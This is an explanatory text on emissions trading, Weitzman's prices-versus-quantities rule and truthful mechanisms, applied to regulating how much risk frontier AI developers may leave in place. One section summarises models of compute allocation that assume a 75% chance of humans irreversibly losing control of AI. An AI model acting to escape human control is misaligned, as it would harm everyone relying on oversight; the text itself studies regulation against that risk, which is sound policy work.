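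Each permit allowed a plant to emit one kilogram during a compliance period of four to six weeks. The regulator gave plants 80% of the permits free, in proportion to the capacity of their boilers and heaters, and offered the rest for sale. Plants traded mainly in weekly auctions, at prices between 5 and 100 rupees. A plant lost 200 rupees from a deposit for each kilogram it emitted above its permits. In the first period, one plant emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for 1,456 and had not posted its deposit. The regulator closed it for two weeks and collected a penalty of more than ten times what the permits would have cost.

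The trial covered ten compliance periods between September 2019 and April 2021, with a break for the COVID-19 lockdown. Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time, whereas only 66% had met the concentration limit before the market began. Without the extra permits that the regulator gave plants after the lockdown, the 99% figure falls to 97%.

Emissions were 20% to 30% lower than in the comparison group, depending on how the researchers filled gaps in the meter readings. Trading was not the only cause, because the cap turned out to be stricter than the old limit, the regulator then tightened it, and more plants complied. The meters alone had no effect on emissions in an earlier randomised trial, and under the old rules the regulator could not use their readings to penalise a plant.

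Greenstone and colleagues estimated costs from the plants' 8,433 bids for permits. The plants in the market also emitted less, so comparing the two groups' spending would have mixed the effect of trading with the effect of a tighter limit. A plant's bids reveal its marginal cost as long as it can't influence the price. The researchers estimated each plant's cost curve using bids from the first half of each period, while plants could still adjust their emissions. They then calculated that, for the same total emissions, the division among plants that the market would produce cost 11% less than the comparison group's division.

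Randomisation makes the two groups comparable, but the 11% depends on a model of how plants bid. The model predicts higher prices than the market produced in the first six periods, perhaps because plants were still learning what pollution control cost them. The estimate also leaves out fixed costs, though a survey found no significant difference between the groups in the total value of their pollution-control equipment.

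A saving of this size is roughly what we would expect from the spread of costs. In one period, if every plant had emitted the average amount, the marginal cost of a plant at the 75th percentile would have been 2.1 times that of a plant at the 25th. For two plants whose marginal costs differ by that much, with cost curves shaped like those of A, B and C, the excess-cost ratio is 1.14 and the saving is about 13%. The close match is partly luck, because half the plants lie outside that range and the curves in Surat have a different shape.

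In a research brief, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues estimate that extending the market to all 906 plants in Surat that burn solid fuel would bring benefits worth at least 25 times its cost. These benefits come from preventing deaths through cleaner air, so a uniform limit might bring many of them too if the regulator enforced it as strictly. Gujarat is setting up a second particulate market in Ahmedabad, according to the news report *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*.

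### Why savings fell short of the forecasts

In the first years of the American programme, plants did not make every profitable trade, although a simulation of the least-cost allocation assumes that they do. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that marginal costs still differed between plants, and that uncertainty about regulation led utilities to change the coal they burned instead of relying on the allowance market. Carlson and colleagues thought that utilities needed time to get used to a system so unlike earlier regulation. Trading in Surat was brisk from the start, but plants there used only 87% of their permits in the first period, compared with at least 95% in the last two.

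Other regulation pushed American utilities towards expensive choices. To protect the jobs of miners in states with high-sulphur coal, some state regulators guaranteed in advance that utilities could recover the cost of scrubbers, but gave no such assurance for other methods. The federal programme gave 3.5 million bonus allowances to firms that installed scrubbers. Chan and colleagues found that 14 of the units they studied had added scrubbers after 1995, at $247 to $1,702 per ton removed, when an allowance cost about $160. These scrubbers added $88 million to compliance costs in 2002, almost half as much as the market saved.

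Earlier rules had already settled some of the choices that a market might have improved. Chan and colleagues left 237 newer American units out of their estimate because older standards determined how those units controlled their emissions. In Surat, every plant had installed control equipment before the market opened, as the old rules required. The market could change how plants ran the equipment, but it could not save them the cost of buying it.

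Cheaper coal and better technology also reduced the value of trading. If every plant's costs halve, the dollar saving from trading halves too. Carlson and colleagues assumed that the programme did not cause the fall in costs, but they acknowledge that the programme may have hastened it, in which case their estimate of the saving is too low.

The 2002 target was also looser than the one in the forecast. With costs like those of A, B and C, halving the amount plants must remove cuts the dollar saving to a quarter. Part of the gap between $784 million and $200 million is therefore due to the looser target and isn't evidence that the market worked badly.

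### The conditions in these markets

Both markets had many participants. The American programme covered more than 1,000 coal-fired units in 2002. In Surat, 95% of the plants each received less than 1% of the permits, and the rules limited how many permits each plant could hold.

Continuous meters measured emissions in both markets. Greenstone and colleagues recount that an earlier particulate market in Chile lacked such monitoring, so it regulated the capacity of boilers. Plants earned no credit for burning cleaner fuel or filtering their smoke, although most of the cheap reductions come from filtering. The market eventually disbanded after many plants switched to natural gas, which had become cheaper.

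C2ES's review *Emissions Trading in the U.S.* recommends permit trading especially for pollutants that do the same harm wherever they are emitted and whose control costs vary widely between sources. The plants in Surat came close to meeting the first condition because they were on average 11 kilometres apart, and smoke from tall chimneys spreads much farther than that.

Regulators could also correct a cap that was too high. In Surat, the first cap was 280 tons a month because the regulator had assumed that every plant would run at full capacity and emit at the maximum concentration allowed. Once the meters gave it better data, it lowered the cap in steps to 170 tons. Permits expired after each compliance period, so plants could not use old ones to postpone the reduction. In the United States, evidence of harm to health led the government in 2003 to propose lowering the cap by 57%. A lower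 cap could prevent further illness, though it could not reverse illness that earlier pollution had caused.

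## Fixing the price or fixing the amount when costs are uncertain

In the three-developer example, a charge of 18 removes exactly 30 units of risk because the regulator correctly estimated the developers' combined costs. Suppose every cost is instead twice what the regulator estimated, so that c is 2 for A, 4 for B and 12 for C. Each developer still stops when its next unit would cost more than 18, but it now reaches that point after half as many units. A removes 9 units, B removes 4.5 and C removes 1.5, for a total of 15 units at a cost of 135.

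Under tradable permits, the developers must remove 30 units whatever the cost. They bid the permit price up to 36, and at that price they again remove 18, 9 and 3 units, for a total cost of 540. A uniform standard also removes 30 units, but the total cost is 900.

Which policy gives the better result depends on how much harm would come from the 15 extra units of risk that the charge leaves in place. Permits remove them at an extra cost of 405, or 27 per unit. If every unit of risk does 18 of harm, the 15 units do 270 of harm, which is less than the cost of removing them, so the charge is better. Suppose instead that one more unit does 18 of harm when 30 units remain, and that this figure rises by g with each further unit left in place. The 15 units then do 270 + 112.5g of harm, which exceeds 405 when g is above 1.2, so permits are better above that value. This is also the slope of the developers'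 joint marginal cost now that costs have doubled, which rises from 18 at 15 units removed to 36 at 30.

### Weitzman's theorem

Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, turned this comparison of slopes into a general rule. He thought most economists vaguely preferred prices and that theory gave them little reason to. A regulator needs the same information to set the right price as to set the right amount, and with full information it gets the same result either way. The results differ only when the regulator has to commit before it knows the costs.

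Let B(S) be the benefit to society of S units of safety effort, meaning the harm that the effort prevents, and let C(S) be the least total cost of supplying it. (Neither letter refers to a developer here.) The regulator's best fixed amount is the Ŝ at which expected marginal benefit equals expected marginal cost. Call their common value m. Close to Ŝ, straight lines approximate both marginal curves:

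marginal cost = m + u + C″(S − Ŝ)

marginal benefit = m + v + B″(S − Ŝ)

Here u is the surprise in marginal cost, with mean zero and variance σ². The surprise in marginal benefit, v, also has mean zero and is unrelated to u. The slope of marginal cost, C″, is positive. The slope of marginal benefit, B″, is negative because each further unit of safety effort prevents less harm than the one before. When B″ is strongly negative, marginal damage rises steeply with the remaining risk.

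If the regulator fixes the amount, the developers supply Ŝ whatever u turns out to be. If it fixes a price, the best one is m. A higher price would on average bring forth more than Ŝ units, and the extra ones are worth less than m. Facing the price m, the developers work until their marginal cost equals m, which gives

S − Ŝ = −u/C″.

The price therefore changes the amount by −u/C″ compared with the fixed amount. The net gain from that change is the area between the two marginal curves:

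(v − u)(S − Ŝ) + ½(B″ − C″)(S − Ŝ)².

Putting in −u/C″ for S − Ŝ turns this into

(u² − uv)/C″ + ½(B″ − C″)u²/C″².

On average u² is σ² and uv is zero, so the expected advantage of the price over the amount is

Δ = σ²/C″ + σ²(B″ − C″)/(2C″²) = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

This expression has the same sign as B″ + C″, so the fixed amount is better if marginal damage is steeper than marginal cost, and the price is better if marginal cost is steeper.

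When marginal damage is steep, falling a few units short does a lot of harm and exceeding the target by a few units prevents very little, so the regulator needs to get the amount right. When marginal cost is steep, an unexpected change in cost hardly affects how much developers do at a given price, so a fixed price misses the target by little, while a fixed amount makes developers pay a great deal for units worth less than they cost. As marginal cost gets steeper still, the choice matters less because both rules produce nearly the same amount. For a given slope of marginal damage, the price's advantage peaks when marginal cost is twice as steep as marginal damage.

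With the original costs of A, B and C, C″ is 0.6. Suppose each developer's marginal cost is equally likely to be 1.8 higher or 1.8 lower than expected, so σ² is 3.24. The charge of 18 then removes 27 units if costs are high and 33 if they are low. The charge is better by 1.8 on average if marginal damage has a slope of 0.2, but the permits are better by 2.7 if the slope is 1.2. These differences are small because the change in cost is small, and doubling that change would quadruple them.

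The rule is easy to get backwards. Oxera's *Analysis of the Interactions and Combinations of Tax and Permit Trading Instruments* (2003) states that permits are better when costs rise steeply and a tax is better when they rise slowly, but the formula implies the opposite.

### What the formula leaves out

The surprise in benefits, v, drops out of the comparison, so a regulator's ignorance of the harm doesn't by itself favour either rule. This holds only if v is unrelated to the surprise in costs, u, and for frontier AI the two probably move together. A waiting period costs a developer most when its own models do much of its research, which is also when self-improvement is most dangerous. A charge would then produce the least safety effort when effort is worth most. With the extra term in Weitzman's formula for this case, fixing the amount is better even if marginal damage is flat, provided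 each extra dollar of marginal cost comes, on average, with more than 50 cents of extra marginal benefit.

The derivation also assumes that a cost surprise shifts the marginal cost curve without changing its slope, but a surprise that doubles every cost makes the curve steeper. *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty* identifies straight-line curves and additive errors as key assumptions of the early theory and replaces them with curves fitted to data and errors that multiply costs. Weitzman dealt with an uncertain slope in a footnote. If the regulator is also unsure how strongly developers respond to a price, B″ has more weight in the formula, which favors fixing the amount.

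He concluded from the extreme cases that fixing the price can do enormous harm if the marginal damage curve is very steep or the marginal cost curve is very flat, while fixing the amount does comparable harm only if both curves are nearly flat. A planner who knows neither slope well might therefore reasonably fix the amount to avoid the worst mistakes.

The choice between fixing the price and fixing the amount doesn't matter if the regulator can correct its rule as soon as it learns the costs. *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (Pizer and Prest) studies an intermediate case, where the government revises its policy from time to time and firms can trade permits across periods. Firms then value a permit today at what they expect it to be worth after the next revision. A government that maximises net benefits to society can use these expectations to reach the best outcome in every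 period with permits, but not with a price. For this to work, a law on frontier AI would have to provide for revisions in advance. However, saving permits would let developers concentrate their remaining risk in a few dangerous months.

### Several developers, and permits that cannot change hands

Weitzman's version for many producers compares a single price with a separate fixed quota for each. Let n similar developers have marginal costs whose surprises each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another. C″ is still the slope of their joint marginal cost. The advantage of the price becomes

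σ²(C″ + kB″)/(2C″²), where k = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

If all the surprises are identical, ρ and k are both 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If they are independent, k is 1/n, because one developer's high cost tends to offset another's low cost and the total amount varies less. A price also automatically shifts work from developers with unexpectedly high costs to those with low ones, which fixed quotas cannot do. Weitzman accordingly found that prices become more favorable relative to quotas as the number of independent producers grows.

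Tradable permits do this shifting too. In a footnote, Weitzman credits the economist J. H. Dales with the idea of fixing the total and letting a market divide it, and observes that the market in effect merges the individual cost functions into one. The question of price or amount then applies to the merged function. The merged surprise has variance kσ², so the advantage of a price over permits is

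kσ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

With three developers and independent cost surprises, tradable permits do better than a price when marginal damage is steeper than marginal cost, but non-tradable quotas do better than a price only when marginal damage is more than three times as steep. Between those two thresholds, the price does worse than permits but better than non-tradable quotas.

The doubled-cost example shows the same gap. Removing the 15 units that the charge leaves in place costs an extra 765 under the uniform standard, or 51 per unit, compared with 27 per unit under permits. If those units do between 27 and 51 of harm each on average, permits are best, the charge is second and the standard is last. Showing that AI risk calls for a fixed amount therefore does not by itself justify a uniform standard.

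Weitzman's quotas are also better than a uniform standard, since the regulator chooses the best quota for each producer given its expected costs. Adar and Griffin (1976), who compared taxes, standards and auctioned permits, likewise assumed standards that equalise marginal costs across firms. In the example, such quotas would be 18, 9 and 3. If all costs doubled together, they would cost 540, the same as permits, because the developers' relative costs would not change. But a regulator could set these quotas only if it already knew which developers had low compliance costs.

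According to *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, fixed quotas may be more efficient than tradable ones if the goods traded are poor substitutes, and tradable quotas are never the best choice if the goods' benefits are independent. For AI, this would apply if removing a unit of risk at A could not make up for a unit left at C.

Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, found that when several governments regulate, each does best to apply the original test to its own slopes, even if they all act strategically, as long as their uncertainties are independent. But California, New York and the European Union now regulate the same few developers, so a cost that surprises one government will probably surprise the others.

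### A catastrophe with a threshold

Weitzman's examples of steep marginal damage include the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming and the minimum defence needed to hold off an attack. In an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft, ordering each airline to supply some is wasteful, but announcing a price and waiting to see how many aircraft turn up would be worse.

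The case for fixing the amount of AI risk has the same form. Suppose the developers' remaining risk is harmless up to 30 units but causes a catastrophe with damage of 720 above that. If compliance costs double, the charge of 18 saves 405 relative to permits but leaves 45 units of risk, which causes the catastrophe. Permits are therefore better by 720 − 405 = 315.

However, nobody knows where such a threshold lies for AI, or whether there is only one. If the regulator thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 50 units, each additional unit of remaining risk in that range raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/40 and the expected damage by 18. Expected marginal damage is therefore constant across the range, and with doubled costs the charge is now better than the permits by 135. The permits don't guarantee safety either, since the chance of catastrophe is one half even when exactly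 30 units remain.

This reply is correct for a moderate catastrophe but fails for a much larger one. If the catastrophe is 100 times worse, at 72,000 ($72 billion), each unit of risk between 10 and 50 adds 1,800 to the expected damage. That is far more than any developer's marginal cost, so the regulator wants exactly 10 units to remain. The cliff returns at that point, because marginal damage drops from 1,800 to zero. A charge of 60 leaves 10 units if costs are as expected. If costs double, it leaves 20 units and a one in four chance of catastrophe, which saves the developers 800 but raises expected damage by 18,000. A charge of 120 would be high enough for doubled costs, but if costs were as expected, it would push C to remove all its risk and waste 900. Permits for 10 units avoid both errors.

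Uncertainty about the threshold favours fixing the price only if the regulator plans to stop within the uncertain range. If it wants to reach a level it is confident is safe, it should fix the amount. If it knows of no safe level above zero and the stakes are this high, either rule would lead developers to remove everything they can.

The probabilities themselves are guesses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concedes that insurers will find it very hard to price the risk of individual frontier companies, and predicts in its 2025 analysis that a government agency would struggle too. Fixing the amount doesn't avoid this problem, because someone still has to choose the total.

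A regulator unwilling to assign probabilities can choose the rule that does best in the worst case. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, which shares its title with Weitzman's paper, allows the regulator any schedule of payments, including rates that change with the amount. The regulator knows the average harm per unit of an activity but not whether the people who most want to do it cause more harm than others. Its best policy is a plain ceiling on the activity, and an appendix extends the case for quantity controls to cost uncertainty of Weitzman's kind. But Kang shows that a uniform tax or subsidy may be best when the regulator knows how harm varies with people's desire to do the activity. For AI, the developers who most want to leave risk in place are those with high marginal costs. A regulator reasoning from the worst case has to assume that these developers are also the most dangerous,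 so that a charge would leave the worst risk in place.

Kang also recounts an objection by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who argued that Weitzman's comparison understates how well prices can work because it allows only a single rate. A charge that rises with the remaining risk, in step with the damage, could do better than either of Weitzman's rules. Weitzman had admitted that he considered only the two simplest instructions because complicated ones are hard to write and understand. Such a charge is also harder to set when there are several developers. The harm from one developer's risk depends on how much risk the others leave in place, so its rate would have to change with their behaviour.

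### Permits with a penalty and a subsidy

A permit market can approximate a rising charge. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposes a scheme in which the regulator issues permits but lets a company exceed its holding if it pays a penalty on each extra unit. The regulator also pays a smaller subsidy for each permit a company leaves unused. No company will pay more for a permit than the penalty or sell one for less than the subsidy, so the market price stays between the two.

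Suppose the regulator issues 30 permits, charges a penalty of 27 for each unit of risk above the permitted total, and pays a subsidy of 12 for each unused permit. If costs are as expected, permits trade at 18 and no one pays the penalty or receives the subsidy. If costs double, the permit price would rise to 36, but developers pay the penalty instead once the price reaches 27. They remove 22.5 units and pay 202.5 in penalties for the 7.5 units above the permitted total. If costs halve, the permit price would fall to 9, but the subsidy makes it worthwhile to remove more risk. A removes all of its 20 units, B removes 12 and C removes 4, and the government pays 72 for the six unused permits.

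| Units removed (spending on safety) | Costs halve | Costs as expected | Costs double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of 18 | 44 (316) | 30 (270) | 15 (135) |
| Tradable permits | 30 (135) | 30 (270) | 30 (540) |
| Uniform standard | 30 (225) | 30 (450) | 30 (900) |
| Permits with penalty of 27 and subsidy of 12 | 36 (196) | 30 (270) | 22.5 (304) |

If marginal damage has a slope of 1.2, the charge and the permits do equally well when costs double, and the mixed scheme beats both by 67.5. In that case, 22.5 units is the best possible amount. When costs halve, the mixed scheme beats the permits by about 25 and the charge by about 72.

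A regulator that chooses the penalty and subsidy well can expect to do at least as well as with a simple charge or simple permits, because both are special cases of this hybrid. Setting the penalty and the subsidy both at 18 produces the charge, and a prohibitive penalty with no subsidy produces ordinary permits. According to Oxera, the main conclusion of the literature is that such hybrids are more efficient when costs are uncertain.

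Developers can also exceed the limit by paying the penalty, so the right penalty depends on the threshold for catastrophe. If that threshold is known to lie just above 30 units, a penalty of 27 lets developers pay to cause the catastrophe. If it could lie anywhere between 10 and 50, the same 7.5 units raise the chance of catastrophe by about 19 percentage points. That increase may be worth accepting if the loss would be 720, but not if it would be 72,000. A regulator who fears the larger loss should set the penalty so high that developers almost never choose to pay it, as in Surat's market.

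### Fixing compute instead of risk

Some proposals for AI fix an amount of something other than risk, such as computing power (compute). The AI Futures Project has suggested minimum shares of compute for safety research and for serving customers, as well as a cap on the existential risk that each frontier company may run, for example 1% a month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies Weitzman's contrast to these two ideas. A risk ceiling holds the danger steady and lets the delay vary with how well safety research works, while compute shares fix when new capabilities arrive and let the danger vary.

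In Gan's model, a ceiling designed to cause a one-year delay causes a 25-month delay if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and a 52-month delay if it is a quarter as productive. This is the doubled-cost problem again, with the cost measured in time. A government might prefer to fix the amount of compute if such a delay would let a foreign rival overtake it.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a second 2026 paper by Gan, examines how much a regulator loses by doing so before it knows how safety research works. The model follows a single developer from the point at which AI fully automates software engineering until it outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The chance that humans irreversibly lose control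 of AI is 75%, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The regulator wants to minimise that chance, but may not delay any capability by more than 12 months or deprive customers of more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months.

The regulator chooses constant shares without knowing which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. The descriptions differ in how productive the research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models, whether it benefits from growing compute, whether danger persists at the end, and whether safety work also speeds up capability research (*spillover*). For each description, Gan finds the best affordable rule for a regulator who knows it to be true. A fixed rule's *regret* under that description is how many percentage points higher the chance of catastrophe is than under this best rule. The regulator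 picks the fixed rule whose largest regret across the 13 descriptions is smallest.

If customers can use all the compute freed when capability research ends, the chosen rule keeps capability research at 50%, raises safety research to 14.5% and leaves 35.5% for customers.

| How safety research works | Catastrophe at full speed | Under the fixed rule | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the baseline | 75.00% | 58.05% | 0.00 |
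| A quarter as productive | 97.92% | 96.75% | 0.00 |
| 1.5 times as productive | 51.11% | 30.71% | 0.00 |
| Danger persists at the end | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0.00 |
| Spillover to capability research | 75.00% | 58.68% | 5.44 |
| Spillover, and research benefits from growing compute | 59.22% | 36.18% | 5.90 |

In all ten descriptions without spillover, this rule is the best on Gan's grid of possible shares, so knowing which description was true would not have led to a better choice. If customers can't use the freed compute, the chosen rule cuts capability research to 41%, and its regret without spillover is still at most 0.15 points. Larger service budgets raise that regret to at most 0.28 points.

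Spillover causes the worst regret because, when safety work also advances capability, a given safety share delays progress less and takes fewer services from customers. An informed regulator would therefore aim for more safety research. Finding out whether spillover exists would reduce the worst regret from 5.90 points to zero, while finding out whether safety research is weak would leave it at 5.90. Gan assumes that this information is free and perfectly reliable, although in practice it is hard to distinguish safety work from capability work.

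A rule with low regret can still leave a high risk of catastrophe. The same rule leaves a chance of catastrophe anywhere between 31% and 99%, because it fixes a share of an input and doesn't control how much risk remains. Regret in percentage points also looks small when the chance of catastrophe is near 100% under every available rule, and Gan notes that measuring regret on the underlying rate of catastrophe could rank the rules differently. The hazards are assumptions, and because the model has only one developer, it cannot show how to divide safety effort among several.

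Keeping the share of compute spent on safety constant does about as much harm as not knowing about spillover. In the baseline, the best constant rule that takes compute only from customers leaves a 57.68% chance of catastrophe. A rule that puts 25.8% of compute into safety early on and returns to 5% later lowers this to 52.14% for the same loss of services. Safety knowledge gained early protects every later model, and because there is less compute early on, customers lose less by giving up a share of it.

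## Getting developers to reveal their costs

A charge or a permit market divides safety effort among developers at the lowest total cost without requiring them to reveal their own costs. But the regulator still needs cost information to choose the total amount of safety effort, and to set a charge correctly the first time when trial and error is too dangerous.

The regulator could ask A, B and C for their values of c and then order the least-cost allocation. If all three are honest, C removes 3 units at a cost of 27. If C reports 12 instead of 6, the regulator assigns it only 1.6 units, which cost it about 7. A has even more to gain. By reporting 2 instead of 1, it cuts its assignment from 18 units to 12.9 and its cost from 162 to 83. Each developer does best by exaggerating more than its rivals do. If all three doubled their figures, the allocation would still be the least-cost one, but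 the regulator would think safety twice as expensive as it is and might require a lower total.

A *truthful mechanism* is a set of rules under which a developer does best by reporting its real cost. What such rules can achieve depends mainly on whether the regulator can pay or charge developers.

### What honesty requires when no money changes hands

Suppose the regulator can neither pay nor charge developers, and every developer always prefers a lighter duty. Suppose also that, with its rivals' reports fixed, developer A would have to remove 10 units if it reported one cost and 8 if it reported another. A would report the cost that led to 8, whatever its true cost. So for honesty to be A's best choice, its duty can't depend on its own report.

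A's duty could still depend on what B and C report. But suppose the rule treats all developers alike. Let φ(a, b) be the duty of a developer whose two rivals report a and b. The duties must add up to 30 whatever the reports are. If all three developers report a, then 3φ(a, a) = 30, so φ(a, a) = 10. If two report a and the third reports b, then 2φ(a, b) + φ(a, a) = 30, so φ(a, b) is also 10. Every developer must therefore remove 10 units in every case, which is the uniform standard. The same argument extends to any number of developers by changing one report at a time.

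A regulator willing to treat developers differently can also set unequal quotas based on something it can observe, such as revenue, or shift work between A and B based on what C reports. But it can't lower a developer's duty because that developer's own cost is high, even though the least-cost allocation requires this. Drawing lots doesn't help in the example either. The three cost functions differ only in scale, so the developers would rank any two lotteries in the same order.

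The result applies to a single kind of duty. With two kinds, a regulator could let each developer choose between a 60-day wait and an expensive outside audit. A developer that relies heavily on its own models for research would presumably choose the audit, which would reveal something about its relative costs without any payment. The regulator would have to be confident that the two duties remove about the same amount of risk.

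The result also changes if developers themselves benefit from safety. Suppose each developer gains 12 from every unit it removes, because a safer model attracts customers or avoids lawsuits. Without regulation, A would remove 12 units, B would remove 6 and C would remove 2. If the regulator requires at least 9 units from everyone, A still removes 12 and B and C remove 9 each, for a total of 30. The three spend 72, 81 and 243 on safety, or 396 in all, compared with 450 when each must remove 10.

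Economists study this as a problem of *optimal delegation*, or how much freedom to give someone who knows more than you do but wants something slightly different. When developers want less safety than the regulator does, the best rule under standard conditions is a minimum that they may exceed. Developer A reveals its low cost by choosing to do more, and has no reason to hide it. The saving is limited because A stops at 12 units, while the least-cost allocation needs 18 from it. The regulator must also know roughly how costs are spread among developers to predict that a minimum of 9 will produce a total of 30.

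### Charging developers for what they cost others

A regulator can use money to make false reports expensive. The schemes below also let it choose the total amount of risk based on the reports, so it needs an estimate of harm. Suppose the marginal harm is 0.6 times the number of units of risk already in place. At 30 units, marginal harm is 18, which equals the developers' joint marginal cost, so 30 units is the right amount of risk to leave.

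*To Tell the Truth* (Kwerel, 1977) combines permits with a subsidy. The regulator first announces how it will use the developers' cost reports, and the developers then submit them. The regulator sells the number of permits at which reported marginal cost equals marginal harm, and promises to pay a subsidy equal to that marginal harm for each permit that a developer holds but doesn't need. If every developer reports honestly, the regulator sells 30 permits, and the subsidy and the market price are both 18.

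Suppose C doubles its reported cost. The regulator issues 30.8 permits and raises the subsidy, and with it the permit price, to 18.46. C's bill for safety effort and permits rises from 333 to 341. If C instead halves its reported cost, the regulator issues only 28.6 permits. Scarcity pushes the price to 18.86, and C's bill rises to about 348. A developer that buys permits therefore does best by reporting its true cost, because exaggerating raises the minimum price and understating makes permits scarce.

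But this holds only if the others tell the truth too. If A and B both double their reported costs, C does best by reporting a cost far below its real one, because that brings the number of permits back to 30 and the price back to 18. Any set of lies that cancel out is therefore also an equilibrium, in which the regulator gets the total right but is wrong about which developer has which costs.

The developers must also buy their permits. If the regulator gives A 10 permits for free, A will have 8 to sell and will gain from anything that raises the price. The scheme also assumes that no developer can move the permit price by its own trading. *Citizens' demand for permits and Kwerel's incentive compatible mechanism for pollution control* shows that firms may no longer have reason to be honest when members of the public buy permits to reduce pollution. A modified version with a minimum price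 fixes this, even when the damage from pollution is uncertain.

Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980), in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, made honesty the best choice whatever the other firms say. Their approach applies a general method, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each participant pays for the effect of its report on everyone else. For the three developers it would work as follows:

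1. Each developer reports its cost function.
2. The regulator finds the division of effort that minimises the sum of harm and reported costs, and orders it.
3. It works out how low harm and the other developers' costs could have been, taken together, if developer i had left no risk in place.
4. Developer i pays the difference between the actual figure and that one.

With C's 17 remaining units of risk, harm is 270 and A and B spend 243, for a total of 513. If C had left no risk, A and B could have spent less on safety, and the lowest possible total would have been about 253. C pays the difference, 260. By the same calculation, A pays 35 and B pays 177.

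Each developer minimises its total expense by reporting its true cost. Developer i bears its own cost plus the charge, which equals the harm plus the other developers' reported costs, minus a figure that i cannot influence. Developer i therefore wants the regulator to minimise the sum of the harm, i's true cost and the others' reported costs, which the regulator does if i reports honestly. If C doubled its reported cost, it would save 20 on safety but pay 27 more in charges.

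Because each developer's charge depends on what the others report, developers can gain by lying together. If all three understated their costs by a fifth, the regulator would order them to remove 33 units instead of 30, and the extra safety would cost more than it is worth. Their combined safety spending and charges would still fall from 742 to 705, because each false report lowers the charges on the other two.

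Another difficulty is that the regulator collects 472 in charges and in general can't return exactly what it collects without basing some developer's refund on that developer's own report, which would restore the reason to lie. Developers would object to losing the money, as they would with an ordinary charge.

*A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons* (Montero, 2008) turned the idea into a sealed-bid auction. Each developer submits the number of permits it would buy at each price. The regulator sells the number of permits at which total demand equals marginal harm, charges everyone the same price, and then gives part of the revenue back.

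In the example, the auction would sell 30 permits at 18 each, so A, B and C would pay 36, 198 and 306 before refunds. Refunds of about 1, 21 and 46 reduce these payments to the 35, 177 and 260 calculated above, and they make it worthwhile to bid honestly. Without refunds, C would have a reason to bid less than the permits are worth to it, because it buys so many that its own demand raises the price. The refund compensates C for that effect.

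Montero found that the refunds fall rapidly as the number of firms grows. If there were ten developers of each type, and harm grew in proportion, C's refund would drop from 15% of its payment to about 1%, and the scheme would be almost an ordinary permit auction.

Honest bidding also remains the best strategy if firms collude. Suppose A, B and C submit one joint bid and share out the permits afterwards. The regulator then charges the group 270 for the whole harm it causes. The group bears its true cost plus the harm, so it wants the same 30 permits that society would choose. The regulator collects 270 instead of 472, but the amount of safety doesn't change.

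All three schemes assume that the regulator knows how harm rises with risk and can measure each developer's remaining risk.

### Paying for safety effort

A government that lacks the power to charge developers, or wants their voluntary agreement, would have to buy safety effort instead. The VCG method can set these payments too, with the regulator paying each developer the amount by which its contribution reduces the others' costs of reaching the target.

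This example assumes that any developer could remove more than 20 units if necessary. Without A, the other two could remove 30 units for 675. With A's help they spend only 108, so A receives the difference, 567. The same calculation gives B 197 and C 57. The regulator pays 821 in total for effort that costs 270.

The real figure is higher because no developer has more than 20 units to remove. Without A, B would have to remove all 20 of its units and C would have to remove 10, at a cost of 700. Losing B would also be more serious, because A would reach its limit.

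| | A | B | C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units removed | 18 | 9 | 3 | 30 |
| Cost of the effort | 162 | 81 | 27 | 270 |
| Payment if the others could remove any amount | 567 | 197 | 57 | 821 |
| Payment with the 20-unit limit | 592 | 311 | 57 | 960 |

A's profit is 675 (or 700 with the limit) minus the total cost of the effort, and A cannot change the 675 or the 700. If A reported 2 instead of 1, it would do less work, but its profit would fall by 33 because its payment would drop by more than its costs. But collusion is very profitable. If all three developers doubled their reported costs, the division of work would stay the same and every payment would double.

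The gap between payment and cost is the *information rent*, which a developer earns only because nobody else knows its cost. Without the 20-unit limit, the rents are 405 for A, 116 for B and 30 for C. A's is the largest because A is the hardest to replace. Rents are much larger when there are few developers, so getting honest cost reports is expensive in a market with only a handful of frontier developers. With ten developers of each type and a target of 300 units, the payments would be 334, 165 and 54, or 553 for each trio instead of 821. That is close to the 540 that each trio would receive at a flat price of 18 per unit.

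A regulator with legal power over developers could recover some of the rent by charging a fixed licence fee. The fee wouldn't affect what developers report as long as it didn't depend on their reports. But a regulator that doesn't know developers' costs can't tell how high a fee each one can afford. A fee that takes most of A's rent would drive C out if C had to pay it too.

### Accepting a dearer allocation to pay less rent

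Information rent is a transfer, so it makes society poorer only through the taxes that finance it. But taxes discourage work and investment, so economists usually assume that raising a dollar costs society more than a dollar. A regulator may therefore prefer a division of effort that has somewhat higher compliance costs but leaves developers with less rent.

Suppose the regulator needs 18 units and deals with a single developer whose c is either 1 or 2, with equal probability. It can also buy safety work elsewhere at 18 per unit. If c is 1, the cheapest plan is for the developer to do all 18 units, at a cost of 162. If c is 2, the developer should do 9 units, at a cost of 81, and the regulator should buy the other 9 elsewhere.

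A developer with the lower cost could claim the higher one and receive 81 for 9 units that cost it 40.5, a profit of 40.5. To make honesty equally attractive, the regulator has to pay it 202.5 for 18 units instead of 162. If the regulator bought only 6 units from a developer that reports the higher cost, a false report would earn a profit of only 18, so the rent paid above cost for honesty would fall from 40.5 to 18. This change would raise the total bill by 9, from 243 to 252, when the cost is high, and save the regulator 22.5 when it is low.

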